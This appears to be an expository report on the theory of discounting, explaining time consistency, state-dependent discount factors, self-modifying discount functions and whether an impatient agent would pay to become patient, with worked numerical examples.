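# Agents That Can Change Their Own Discount Function, and What This Means for Stable Preferences

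## Discount functions and three kinds of stability

Most choices have effects at different times, so an agent needs a way to compare a benefit next year with a benefit today. A discount function does this by weighting each outcome by how far off it is. Economists have used such functions since the 1930s to describe saving and borrowing. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, they determine how much later rewards count. Nearly all of this work treats the function as fixed, but new questions arise when an agent's own actions, learning or training can change it.

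Suppose an agent gives value arriving next year half the weight it gives value arriving now. Someone offers to raise that weight to nine tenths, perhaps through training or an edit to the agent's code. The agent has 10 units of value, which it can use now or invest to get 15 next year. By its present weights the investment is worth 7.5, so it would rather use the 10 now. After the change the investment would be worth 13.5, so it would invest. Accepting the change therefore loses the agent 2.5 units by its present weights, while refusing loses it 3.5 by the weights it would have afterwards. Both judgments use the same facts about the investment and differ only in the weights.

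### Weights and horizons

Let D(t) stand for the weight an agent now gives to a unit of value arriving t steps from now, with D(0) = 1. The agent ranks its options by the weighted sum

D(0)u₀ + D(1)u₁ + D(2)u₂ + …

where uₜ is the value that arrives after t steps. Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, likens the function to an exchange rate between times: someone who will part with a doughnut today only for two tomorrow has D(1) = ½.

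Doubt about later outcomes and attachment to particular dates can both easily be mistaken for time preference. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt that it will happen, and reserve "time preference" for the preference for having the same value sooner. Strictly speaking, an agent becomes more patient only when it gives later outcomes more weight for their own sake. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gives the example of champagne on 26 September, which a person may value because the day is near or because it is their birthday. Only the weight that comes from nearness grows as the day approaches, and only that weight belongs in the discount function D.

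Under geometric discounting, which economists usually call exponential, each step multiplies the weight by the same discount factor γ, so D(t) = γᵗ. A higher γ means more patience. The weights sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which serves as the agent's effective horizon. This horizon is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99, so a small increase in γ can make it ten times as long. In both cases, a little under two thirds of the total weight falls within the horizon.

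Hyperbolic discounting uses weights such as 1/(1+t). The first step of delay halves the weight, but the eleventh reduces it by only a twelfth. Researchers adopted this shape because it seemed to fit people's answers to questions about delayed rewards. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which Frederick and colleagues convert to average annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. They attribute the decline in rates to short delays, because they find no further decline across studies with horizons of a year or more.

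Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a compromise that simplifies calculation. It sets D(0) = 1 and D(t) = βγᵗ for every later step, with β below 1. All delayed rewards are therefore reduced by the same factor β, in addition to the geometric discounting by γᵗ.

| Delay in steps | Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Geometric, γ = 0.99 | Hyperbolic, 1/(1+t) | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
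| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

At short delays, the hyperbolic agent is much less patient than the geometric agent with γ = 0.9. At a delay of 100 steps, however, it gives rewards more than 300 times as much weight as the geometric agent does, so a single number can't be used to rank the two by patience.

### A plan that comes undone

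*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a small example of how hyperbolic weights can reverse a preference. An agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). It knows on Monday that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 units that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 are worth 16 × ½ = 8 and the 30 are worth 30 × ⅓ = 10, so the agent wants its Tuesday self to wait. On Tuesday the 16 are worth 16 and the 30 are worth 30 × ½ = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

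When the agent moves from Monday to Tuesday, the weight it gives Wednesday falls from two thirds of Tuesday's weight to half. The agent has learned nothing overnight, and the payments and the formula are the same.

A geometric agent with a fixed γ cannot reverse itself like this, however impatient it is. On Monday it compares 16γ with 30γ², and on Tuesday it compares 16 with 30γ, which is the same comparison divided by γ. With γ = 0.5 it prefers the 16 on both days, and with γ = 0.6 it prefers the 30 on both days.

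Reversals can cost an agent everything. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe one that counts the present step and the next one in full and ignores whatever lies beyond. At each step it may cash in or wait, and the payment on offer rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. Waiting one more step always looks better, so the agent always intends to cash in next time and ends up with nothing, forever. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 would wait two steps and take the 3/4. (An agent that foresaw its own reversals might guard against them, but this one does not foresee them.)

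### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows that the hyperbolic shape alone does not explain the Tuesday reversal, because the term "constant discounting" conflates three separate properties. Suppose an agent, judging at date t, is indifferent between x units at date t + a and y units at date t + b.

- Stationarity: still judging at t, it is also indifferent between x at t′ + a and y at t′ + b, for any other date t′. Both outcomes move and the moment of judging stays where it was.
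- Time invariance: judging at t′, it is indifferent between x at t′ + a and y at t′ + b. The moment of judging moves along with the outcomes.
- Time consistency: judging at t′, it is indifferent between x at t + a and y at t + b. The outcomes keep their calendar dates and only the moment of judging moves.

In each condition, the second indifference also implies the first. Comparing how four agents answer the same three questions about the 16-or-30 choice shows how the conditions differ.

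| Agent | Monday: 16 today or 30 tomorrow? | Monday: 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday? | Tuesday: 16 today or 30 tomorrow? | Property that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.6 throughout | 30 | 30 | 30 | All three |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1+t) throughout | 16 | 30 | 16 | Time invariance |
| Wary of the payer on Monday, reassured by Tuesday | 16 | 30 | 30 | Time consistency |
| Geometric, γ = 0.6 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday | 30 | 30 | 16 | Stationarity |

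Stationarity requires the two Monday answers to match. Time invariance requires the same answer to "today or tomorrow" on both days. Time consistency requires the same answer about Tuesday and Wednesday whichever day the agent gives it. If any two of these matches hold, all three answers are the same, so the third match also holds. Halevy uses this reasoning, stated in terms of indifference, to prove that any two of the properties imply the third. An agent can therefore have all three properties, one, or none, but never exactly two.

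The wary agent is based on Halevy's example about real experimental subjects. A subject who does not yet trust the experimenter takes a payment today over a larger one tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both payments were later. The subject would still wait once the experimenter had turned up with the cash, and so has not changed their mind. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* makes the same point about surveys. Suppose someone takes $100 now over $120 in a week, but says she would wait the week if both payments were a year away. Her answers violate stationarity, but she gave them both at the same time, and a reversal requires choices at two different times. She may well stick to her second answer when the year is up. Predicting that she won't requires assuming time invariance. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that time consistency has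 some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

The agent in the table's last row matters most for any theory of changing discount functions. As Frederick and colleagues point out in a footnote, a person who discounts at one constant rate today and a different constant rate tomorrow is a geometric discounter on both days but still has inconsistent preferences. This is true whether the person becomes more or less patient. If γ rises overnight from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, the agent plans on Monday to take the 16 on Tuesday, which it values at 8 against 7.5 for the 30, but on Tuesday it waits for the 30. It has abandoned the plan that was better by Monday's weights, even if an onlooker might see the change as maturity.

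An agent that changes its discount function violates time invariance, because it now answers the same question, at the same distance in time, differently from before. By Halevy's result, it can then have at most one of the other two properties, so it can discount geometrically at every date or keep to its plans, but not both.

### Changing weights that keep plans intact

Which changes leave plans alone? Lattimore and Hutter give an exact answer. They let the agent have a separate discount vector for each date, where dₖ(t) is the weight that it gives at date k to a reward arriving at calendar date t. The agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

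dₖ(t) = αₖ d₁(t) for all t ≥ k.

Each later vector must be a multiple of the first over the dates that remain.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number rescales the scores of all plans and preserves their order, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose that a later vector changes the ratio between the weights of two remaining dates. Suppose also that the agent chooses between a reward at one date and a reward at the other, sized so that they score equally under the first vector. One of them then scores higher under the later vector. If that reward is made slightly smaller, it scores lower than the other under the first vector but still higher under the later one, which is a strict reversal. The ratio must therefore stay the same for every pair of remaining dates, so the whole later vector is a multiple of the original.

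On Monday, the hyperbolic agent gives Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday weights of 1, ½ and ⅓. To keep to its plan on Tuesday, it must still weight Tuesday and Wednesday in the ratio 3 to 2, for instance as 1 and ⅔. The 30 are then worth 20 on Tuesday, and the agent waits. If it instead restarts the hyperbolic formula on Tuesday, the weights are 1 and ½, the 30 are worth only 15, and it abandons the plan. An agent that starts with hyperbolic weights can therefore stay consistent only if its discount function, counted from the present, changes as time passes.

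The same condition implies Strotz's older theorem. If the agent applies one discount formula afresh at each date, its second vector gives date t + 1 the weight that its first vector gave date t. Consistency therefore requires d₁(t) = α₂ d₁(t + 1) for every t, so the ratio of successive weights is constant and the discounting is geometric. Strotz proved this for continuous time and illustrated it with an allocation between 1957 and 1958 that a person makes in 1956 and confirms a year later.

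Many other discount functions are also consistent if they don't restart. An agent with a known final date can give full weight to everything before it and none to anything after, and its shrinking horizon never makes it abandon a plan. Another example is power discounting, which gives calendar date t a weight of t to the power −β, with β above 1, whatever the date of judging. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) point out in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* that the agent's effective horizon grows with age. With β = 2, the agent at date 1 gives the next date a quarter of the weight of the present one. That rises to 83 percent by date 10 and 98 percent by date 100. The agent goes from extreme short-sightedness to great patience without overturning any plans, because its first discount vector already included this change. A change that the first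 vector did not include can overturn plans, even if it leads to the same final weights.

Small departures do limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter use the first date's weights to measure the loss from choosing at each later date by that date's own vector. With rewards between 0 and 1, this loss cannot exceed the sum of the differences between successive vectors, plus the difference between the first vector and the last one that matters, plus an arbitrarily small error term. Rounding errors in a geometric agent are therefore harmless. But the same paper constructs cases in which the loss comes close to this bound, so an agent that shifts its weights a little at each of a thousand steps may still suffer a large total loss.

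### How fixed geometric discounting became standard

The standard model dates from a short 1937 article by the economist Paul Samuelson. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson mainly wanted a way to measure utility, and that observing how someone spreads an income over time provided one. Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity" and called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a discounted sum of this kind. He noticed that the results stay the same if the person always discounts from the present moment instead of from the start of the period. Strotz later showed that only a constant discount rate gives this consistency.

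The model became popular despite these reservations. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound-interest formula, and say evidence played little part. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms, which gave it more authority, although he did not argue that it was psychologically or normatively plausible. Callender traces how Strotz's theorem then turned a convenient model into a norm. If every other function that restarts at each date leads to reversals, and others can exploit those reversals, then geometric discounting seems rationally required. Strotz had been more careful, and remarked right after the proof that nothing so far explained why anyone should discount this way. Callender rejects the norm outright and holds that other kinds of discounting are often rational.

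Reinforcement learning also has a practical reason to use geometric weights, which keep the total discounted reward finite even if an agent collects rewards forever. If no single reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). The weights 1/(1+t) do not guarantee a finite total, because their own sum grows without limit.

Tractability and finite sums are reasons to choose γᵗ over other shapes at any one moment, but neither requires γ to stay the same over time. The assumption that it does drew much less scrutiny. Halevy observes that most of the literature assumed time invariance without stating it, and so looked for the source of inconsistent choices in failures of stationarity. In 2019, Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no model of an inconsistent agent able to rewrite its own preferences. They suggest this is because people generally cannot change their preferences very much.

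## When an agent's actions affect how it discounts

An agent's actions can change how heavily it discounts without changing what it prefers. Suppose someone who eats well today cares a little less about next week, and they know this and allow for it when they plan. Their discounting varies with their dinners, but they never regret a plan. Someone else may plan as if they will always discount the way they do now, then find after a good dinner that the plan no longer appeals to them. Both have endogenous discounting, meaning discounting that depends on their own choices or on the states those choices lead to, but only the second person's preferences change.

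In this report, a *nested* agent has one ranking of whole futures that already includes every later discount factor. A *shifting* agent applies its current factor to the whole future until it acquires a new one. The literature often uses one name for both cases. For example, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reviews Strotz's inconsistent planners and models with state-dependent factors under the heading "variable discounting".

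### One ranking that includes the dependence

The economist Hirofumi Uzawa proposed a nested model in 1968, and Larry Epstein and Allan Hynes developed another in 1983. The general form is

V(t) = u(c(t)) + β(c(t)) · V(t+1)

where c(t) is what the agent consumes or does at date t, u is the value of that step, and β is the factor that multiplies everything later. (This β is not the constant of quasi-hyperbolic discounting.) Seen from date 0, the weight on date 3 is β(c(0)) × β(c(1)) × β(c(2)), so it depends on everything the agent does before then.

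Such an agent is time consistent. Once today's act is settled, V(t) is a constant plus a positive multiple of V(t+1). The continuation with the highest V(t+1) therefore also has the highest V(t), and the agent will use V(t+1) tomorrow to rank its remaining options. Lattimore and Hutter's condition holds along every path because tomorrow's weights are today's multiplied by 1/β(c(t)). This does not contradict Strotz's theorem, which covers only discounting that depends on delay alone.

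*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) comes close to proving the converse, that a consistent agent must be nested. Pitis starts from seven axioms. Four are the usual axioms of expected utility, and a fifth makes the agent indifferent to what it would have done in situations that cannot arise. The sixth is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank plans the same way just before an action and just after it. The seventh requires the effect of very distant steps to fade.

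The proof compares the agent's utilities before and after an action. Both sets of utilities represent the same preferences over gambles, and two such sets can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. If R(s,a) is the constant for action a in state s, and Γ(s,a) is the multiplier, then

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

where Π is the plan for later steps, s′ is the next state and E is the expected value. R plays the part of a reward and Γ the part of a discount factor. Nothing in the axioms makes Γ the same for every action, so consistency gives no reason to prefer a fixed γ.

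In the Epstein–Hynes model, consumption matters only through the factor. Senesi (2023), in *Consumption sequences and time preference*, writes it in discrete time as

U = −Σ exp(−[u(c(1)) + … + u(c(t))])

with the sum running over all dates t. Every period counts as −1, and consuming c multiplies the weight of that period and all later ones by exp(−u(c)). A constant level of consumption that gives a factor of 0.9 has a total value of −9. A higher level that gives a factor of 0.8 has a total value of −4. The agent therefore prefers the richer life, although it discounts more heavily while living it.

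Senesi also shows that this agent becomes more impatient as its remaining life shortens. The measure of impatience is the premium the agent demands tomorrow for giving up a little consumption today, when consumption is otherwise the same on both days. With a factor of 0.5, the premium is 133 percent when two periods remain after the present one and 200 percent when one remains. Even so, the agent's younger self would have endorsed every choice its older self makes.

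### A test for a real change of preference

Suppose an agent's discount factor is 0.9 today and will be 0.5 tomorrow. Today, a nested agent weights tomorrow at 0.9 and the day after at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A shifting agent uses 0.9 throughout, so it weights the same days at 0.9 and 0.81. When tomorrow comes, both agents will give the following day half the weight of the current one. The table shows how each agent chooses between 10 units tomorrow and 15 the day after.

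| Agent | Weights today on the next two dates | Their ratio | Choice judged today | Choice judged tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 0.90, 0.45 | 0.5 | 10 (9 against 6.75) | 10 (10 against 7.5) |
| Shifting | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.9 | 15 (12.15 against 9) | 10 (10 against 7.5) |

The test is to have the agent rank the same options before and after the change, with all the options falling after the change and no new information in between. If the ranking reverses, the agent's preferences have changed. The fall from 0.9 to 0.5 doesn't show this, since both agents undergo it. In Halevy's terms, the nested agent in the table is time consistent but not stationary, and the reverse is true of the shifting agent.

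*A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025) uses control theory to express the same idea, that the best action at each moment must not depend on when the agent made the plan.

The agent's choice reverses only if the ratio of the two rewards lies between the old discount factor and the new one, as 10/15 lies between 0.5 and 0.9. If the shifting agent were offered 10 tomorrow or 30 the day after, it would pick the 30 on both days and seem steady. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows more generally that, in a decision process with finitely many states and actions, the discount factors from 0 up to 1 split into finitely many intervals, and the same policies are optimal throughout each interval. An agent's factor can therefore change somewhat without affecting what the agent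 does in a given environment, so steady behaviour is weak evidence of steady preferences.

The distinction also determines how an agent evaluates an offer to change its weights. In the example that opened the previous section, an agent could use 10 units now or get 15 next year, and raising next year's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 was a loss by its present weights. A nested agent would apply the new factor as soon as it considered accepting, so it would value acceptance at 13.5 and refusal at 10, and would accept. The two agents have the same factor today and face the same offer, so an agent's present factor is not enough to predict its response.

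### Paying to care less about a bad future

Nested agents are consistent, but they can have a strange incentive. Suppose that act A pays 1 now and carries a factor of 0.9, while act B pays nothing and carries a factor of 0.5. If the future is worth −5 whichever act the agent chooses, A is worth 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 and B is worth −2.5. The agent chooses B. It gives up a unit today, and the same bad future arrives, but its ranking gives that future less weight. B wins whenever the future is worth less than −2.5. (When the future is good, the same arithmetic can favour paying for a higher factor, which is the subject of the next section.)

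*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) reports this incentive in a simulation where a taxi had to collect a passenger and drive them to a destination. The taxi received −1 for each step, plus a small penalty for turning, but no penalty for a successful pickup or drop-off. White wanted the pickup to end one part of the task, and in one version set the discount factor to 0 whenever the taxi was at the pickup platform with the passenger aboard. The taxi collected the passenger, drove off, then turned round and went back to the platform. Returning cut off all later penalties and was worth −2.6, which was better than the total penalty for driving to the destination. The taxi therefore stayed near the platform indefinitely and never delivered the passenger.

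White solved the problem by attaching the discount factor to the pickup itself, so that the taxi could not trigger it again simply by returning. With a factor of 0 on the pickup, the taxi completed the trip at a total reward of −8, but it wasted turns because it ignored which way it would be facing afterwards. A factor of 0.1 on the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere gave the best route, with a total of −7.7. The hovering taxi had been consistent throughout, since it always chose what gave it the highest discounted reward.

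How odd this incentive is depends on whether the zero point of the value scale means anything. Suppose we add 10 to the total value of every plan in the earlier example. This doesn't change the ranking, but to keep the equation true we must also raise each act's immediate reward by 10 times one minus its discount factor. The immediate reward is then 2 for A and 5 for B, and the future is worth 5. B still beats A by one unit, 7.5 to 6.5, but the agent now seems to be taking a large immediate reward at the expense of a good future. Both descriptions fit every choice the agent makes. Similarly, the agent in the Epstein–Hynes formula consumes only to shrink the weight on an endless run of −1s. The formula is just one way to represent a preference for consuming more, so the −1s need not mean that the agent is escaping misery.

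The incentive is therefore troubling only when something besides the ranking sets the zero point of the reward scale. If −5 measures actual suffering, for example, an agent that picks B has given up reward without relieving any of that suffering. A designer who specifies rewards and discount factors separately also sets a zero point, perhaps without noticing. Adding 1 to the reward of every step in an endless task doesn't change the agent's choices when γ is a single constant, but it can reverse them when the discount factors depend on the agent's acts. If the −5 comes from a reward of −0.5 per step forever, discounted by a factor of 0.9, then after adding 1 to every step, A gives a reward of 2, B gives 1, and the future is worth 5. The agent now prefers A, by 6.5 to 3.5.

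### The factor as a chance of survival

A discount factor can also represent the probability that the agent will still be there to receive the next reward. White's framework allows this reading. In it, a factor of 0 marks the end of a task, and a routine that may stop at any step has a factor of one minus the chance of stopping at that step.

On this reading, the nested rule is ordinary probability. An agent with a 0.9 chance of surviving this year, and a 0.5 chance of surviving next year if it survives this one, has a 0.45 chance of surviving both. If it knew these figures and still used 0.81 for the second year, it would have the odds wrong. Act B also looks much less strange, because it halves the chance that the future happens at all. The agent gives up one unit to make an outcome worth −5 less likely. Zero also has a definite meaning here, as the value of ceasing to exist or of the task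 ending.

The arithmetic is the same whether the discount factor reflects the agent's risk of death or how much less it cares about later rewards, so choices about its own later rewards can't show which reading is right, but other choices can. Suppose that a payment will go to the agent's child next year whether or not the agent is alive. An agent that discounts only for its own risk of death gives the payment full weight, while an agent that cares less about next year still discounts it. An observer could also count how often such agents survive. A discount factor above 1 can't be a probability. A higher chance of survival makes later outcomes more likely, but it doesn't make the agent more patient.

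When risks vary with age, the discount weights depend on two dates. *Time consistent portfolio strategies for a general utility function* (2026) adopts a discount function h(t,s), where t is the date of judging and s is the date of the outcome, partly because an investor's horizon may be the unknown date of their death. Survival probabilities give consistent weights, though not every function of two dates does. If S(t) is the chance, judged at the start, of living to date t, then someone alive at t has a chance S(s)/S(t) of reaching s. The weights at t are therefore the original weights multiplied by 1/S(t), which meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency.

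The survival reading can produce hyperbolic weights without reversals. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, mention work by Peter Sozou from 1998 that treats discounting as uncertainty about a hazard rate, the rate at which some danger strikes. Suppose the hazard is constant but unknown, and the agent's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 per step. Averaging over the possible hazards gives a 1/(1+t) chance of surviving t steps, which is the hyperbolic formula. An agent that survives from Monday to Tuesday has learned that the hazard is probably lower than it thought. Its chance of reaching Wednesday is now (1/3)/(1/2) = ⅔, not the ½ it would get by restarting the formula and ignoring that evidence. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, it therefore waits for the 30 units, as it had planned.

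### When a best plan exists

With a fixed discount factor below 1 and limited rewards, every plan has a finite value. When factors vary, some may exceed 1, and economists have practical reasons to allow this. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024), by Thomas Sargent and John Stachurski, cites historical records in which the discount rate was negative, and the factor therefore above 1, about a third of the time.

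Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, replace the requirement that every discount factor be below 1 with a weaker condition they call eventual discounting. It holds if, for some number of steps n, the expected product of the first n factors is below 1 from every starting state. In one macroeconomic model they check, the factor starts at 1.02, stays there each period with a probability of at most 0.82, and otherwise drops below 1 for good. The condition holds because the expected weight of staying in the high state shrinks by at least 16 percent per step (1.02 × 0.82 is about 0.84).

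The condition can fail even when the average discount factor is low, if high factors come in runs. Stachurski and Zhang examine factors whose logarithm averages −0.05, which corresponds to a typical factor of about 0.95. When the factor varies little and returns to normal fairly quickly, the long-run growth rate of the weights is 0.956 per step. With twice the volatility and somewhat more persistence, high factors tend to follow one another and multiply, so the growth rate rises to 1.006 and the condition fails.

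Their theorem covers only factors that outside events drive, and they leave open the case in which the agent's own acts matter. Sargent and Stachurski settle that case for finitely many states and actions. They write the factor as β(x,a,x′), which depends on the current state x, the act a and the next state x′. For each policy σ they build a matrix L_σ by multiplying every factor by the probability of the transition it belongs to. A best policy exists if

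ρ(L_σ) < 1 for every policy σ

where ρ, the spectral radius, is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. It measures how fast the expected weights grow per step in the long run.

The condition covers every policy because the agent's actions determine its discount factors. Suppose one action has a discount factor of 1.2 and moves the agent to a second state, where the only action has a factor of 0.7 and moves it back. Each round trip multiplies the weights by 0.84, so the condition holds. If the agent could instead repeat the first action forever and earn 1 each time, its total would grow without limit. The condition also can't be relaxed when all rewards are positive, because *Dynamic Programming* proves that a policy then has a finite, positive value in every state only if its spectral radius is below 1.

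Epstein, and Richard Meyer before him, reached the stricter conclusion that no factor may exceed 1. Pitis attributes this to their assumption that the agent assigns a bounded utility to every conceivable sequence of states and acts. If an act has a factor above 1, repeatedly adding it to the start of a sequence makes the sequence's utility grow without bound, contradicting the assumption. Pitis objects that many of these sequences could never happen, and that a chess player doesn't need to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever. The objection holds when the environment prevents the repetition, as in the round trip above. But if the agent can keep repeating the act, Pitis's own seventh axiom also rules out a factor above 1, because it requires that the distant future eventually stop mattering.

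### Which results survive

Most of the theory of fixed discounting still holds for nested agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard result that, with finitely many states and actions and a fixed γ, some optimal policy always picks a single definite act in each state. Sargent and Stachurski show that this remains true under the spectral-radius condition. The agent can still find the best act by comparing each act's immediate payoff plus the discounted value of what follows, and the standard algorithms still converge to the right answer. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a deterministic optimal policy also exists when the discount factor depends on the date as well as on the state, the act and the next state. The best act in a state may then differ from one date to the next,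 so an unchanging policy may no longer be optimal.

Value iteration is an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state. With a fixed γ of 0.9, each round cuts the largest possible error by at least a tenth. With factors above 1, a round can increase the error. In the round-trip example, one round may multiply it by 1.2, although two rounds together multiply it by 0.84. Stachurski and Zhang regard losing the guarantee of progress in every round as the only significant weakening of the main results, and as unavoidable once factors exceed 1.

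A model with a fixed discount factor also cannot always replace one with varying factors. Pitis proves that, for any nested agent with an optimal policy and any γ below 1, exactly one set of rewards makes a fixed-γ model match the value of the best plan and of every first step away from it. The values can differ for worse plans. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and may climb down but not up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the high path 50 and on the middle path 0. A model with γ fixed at 0.9 that fits the optimal behaviour assigns −30 to the high path and −20 to the middle path, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs for every γ. It would never affect an agent that always finds the best plan, but an agent that has to settle for second best could pick the wrong path.

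Agents whose discounting shifts lose much more, because they have no single ranking to maximise. Gan and colleagues treat such an agent as a series of players in a game, one for each date. Each player knows how the later ones will discount. Gan and colleagues look for an equilibrium rather than a best plan, meaning a set of moves in which no player gains by changing only its own.

Lattimore and Hutter had proved that such an equilibrium always exists, and Gan and colleagues show how to construct one when the discount factors approach a limit, apart from certain exceptional values. But deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a particular act is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. With a constant discount factor, finding a best policy takes only polynomial time.

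The equilibrium can also lead an agent to act against its successors. In one of their examples, the first player has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later players have 0.8. The first player would like to stay where it is, but its more patient successor would then move on through a step that yields nothing. The first player therefore takes 4 units and moves to a state where every later step yields 3, which prevents the successor from taking its preferred route.

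## Can an impatient agent choose to become patient?

Some people spend time and money on becoming more patient. They take courses, keep budgets or make a habit of picturing their old age. Becker and Mulligan (1997), in *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference*, treat this as an investment like any other. Their consumer has resources A and divides them between present consumption c₀, later consumption c₁ and spending S on valuing the future more, so as to maximise

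u₀(c₀) + β(S) · u₁(c₁), subject to c₀ + c₁ + S = A.

The discount factor β rises with S, though each further unit of spending raises it by less. At the best plan, the last unit of resources is worth the same in all three uses:

u₀′(c₀) = β(S) · u₁′(c₁) = β′(S) · u₁(c₁).

The first two terms are the usual balance between spending and saving. The third is the return on patience. It depends on the whole of later utility, u₁(c₁), because a higher β increases the weight on everything the consumer will enjoy later. Someone with a good later life ahead therefore gains more from a rise in β, which in turn increases the gain from each unit saved.

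An example shows what this predicts about wealth. Suppose utility is the square root of consumption in both periods, and a course that costs 1 unit raises β from 0.5 to 0.6. For a consumer with 10 units, the best plan is worth 3.54 without the course and 3.50 with it. For a consumer with 20 units, the figures are 5.00 and 5.08, so only the richer consumer takes the course.

Mortality has the opposite effect. If the richer consumer has only a 50% chance of living to the second period, the best plan is worth 4.61 without the course and 4.55 with it, so the consumer no longer takes the course. An addiction that halves the utility of everything consumed later gives the same figures. In this model, addiction can therefore cause impatience as well as result from it.

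Becker and Mulligan say that most of the evidence on consumption, saving and inequality fits these predictions. However, a link between wealth and patience is weak support, because patience also leads people to save more and so become richer. The predictions also require later utility to be positive. If u₁(c₁) is negative, the consumer has a reason, under the same formula, to pay for a lower β, like the agents in the previous section that paid to care less about a bad future.

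### Elster's objection

The philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster thinks that the investment makes no sense for an impatient person. Elster (1997), in *More than Enough*, a review of Becker's book *Accounting for Tastes*, argues that anyone who wants to be moved by long-term concerns is already moved by them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person who pays for patience needs a reason to do so at the time of paying.
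2. The benefit of patience is that it leads to better outcomes later.
3. Later outcomes give a person a reason to act now only as far as the person already cares about them.
4. So a person has a reason to pay for patience only as far as they are already patient.

Elster's argument is decisive for someone who gives the future no weight at all, but most impatient people give it some. A person who values next year half as much as this year still cares somewhat about next year, and the argument doesn't show why that couldn't be reason enough to become more patient.

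The argument also concerns a person's reasons for becoming patient, but patience can change without such reasons. Illness, age or other people might alter it. Alan and Ertac (2017), who designed a school programme to make children more forward-looking, take Becker and Mulligan's theory to mean that people can learn to focus on the future. The children don't need to want to learn this beforehand, because someone else has decided to teach them.

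### The fridge and the pill

In *Theorizing about patience formation*, the Norwegian social scientist Ole-Jørgen Skog (2001) calls people patient to the extent that future consequences motivate what they do. Someone who sees those consequences clearly but can't take them into account when deciding is not patient. Investing in a better future is therefore different from investing in patience. An example with cake shows why an impatient person might want to do the first but refuse to do the second.

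Suppose a person has nine pieces of cake to eat over two days, and eating c pieces in a day gives a utility of ln c, the natural logarithm of c. The person cares equally about both days, but the cake goes stale overnight and gives half as much utility tomorrow. The best plan is to eat six pieces today and three tomorrow, which is worth ln 6 + ½ ln 3 = 2.34. Now suppose the person can trade one piece for a fridge that keeps the cake fresh. They would then eat four pieces each day, which is worth ln 4 + ln 4 = 2.77, so the trade is worth making.

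Now suppose the cake stays fresh, but the person gives tomorrow half the weight of today. The best plan is again six pieces today and three tomorrow, worth 2.34. A pill costs one piece and raises the discount factor from 0.5 to 1, after which the person would eat four pieces each day. In Becker and Mulligan's formula, the pill is worth 2.77, the same as the fridge. But the person deciding whether to take it still has a discount factor of 0.5, so eating four pieces each day is worth only ln 4 + ½ ln 4 = 2.08, and the person should refuse the pill.

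The next table scores each outcome by the weights the person has before the pill and by those they would have afterwards.

| Choice | Pieces today and tomorrow | Value with tomorrow at half weight | Value with tomorrow at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 6 and 3 | 2.34 | 2.89 |
| Pill for one piece | 4 and 4 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| Free pill | 4.5 and 4.5 | 2.26 | 3.01 |

Giving up one piece for the pill is a bad trade by both sets of weights. Even someone who had taken it would rather have had the six and three. The pill looked worthwhile in Becker and Mulligan's formula only because 2.77 uses the later weights and 2.34 uses the present ones.

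Even a free pill is a loss by the person's present weights. They could have eaten four and a half pieces a day without it, but they preferred six and three. A pill that changes only the discount factor adds no new ways to divide the cake. It changes which division the person picks, and without it they would already pick the best one by their present weights. This reasoning holds for any starting factor and any price, and theorems about self-modifying agents extend it well beyond this example.

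The case for the fridge is less robust because it depends on where the utility scale has its zero. The function ln c is zero at one piece. If utility were zero at one whole cake instead, the plan without a fridge would be worth −0.95 and the plan with one −1.62, because staleness would halve a negative utility, bringing it closer to zero. Taking the pill is worse by 0.26 on either scale.

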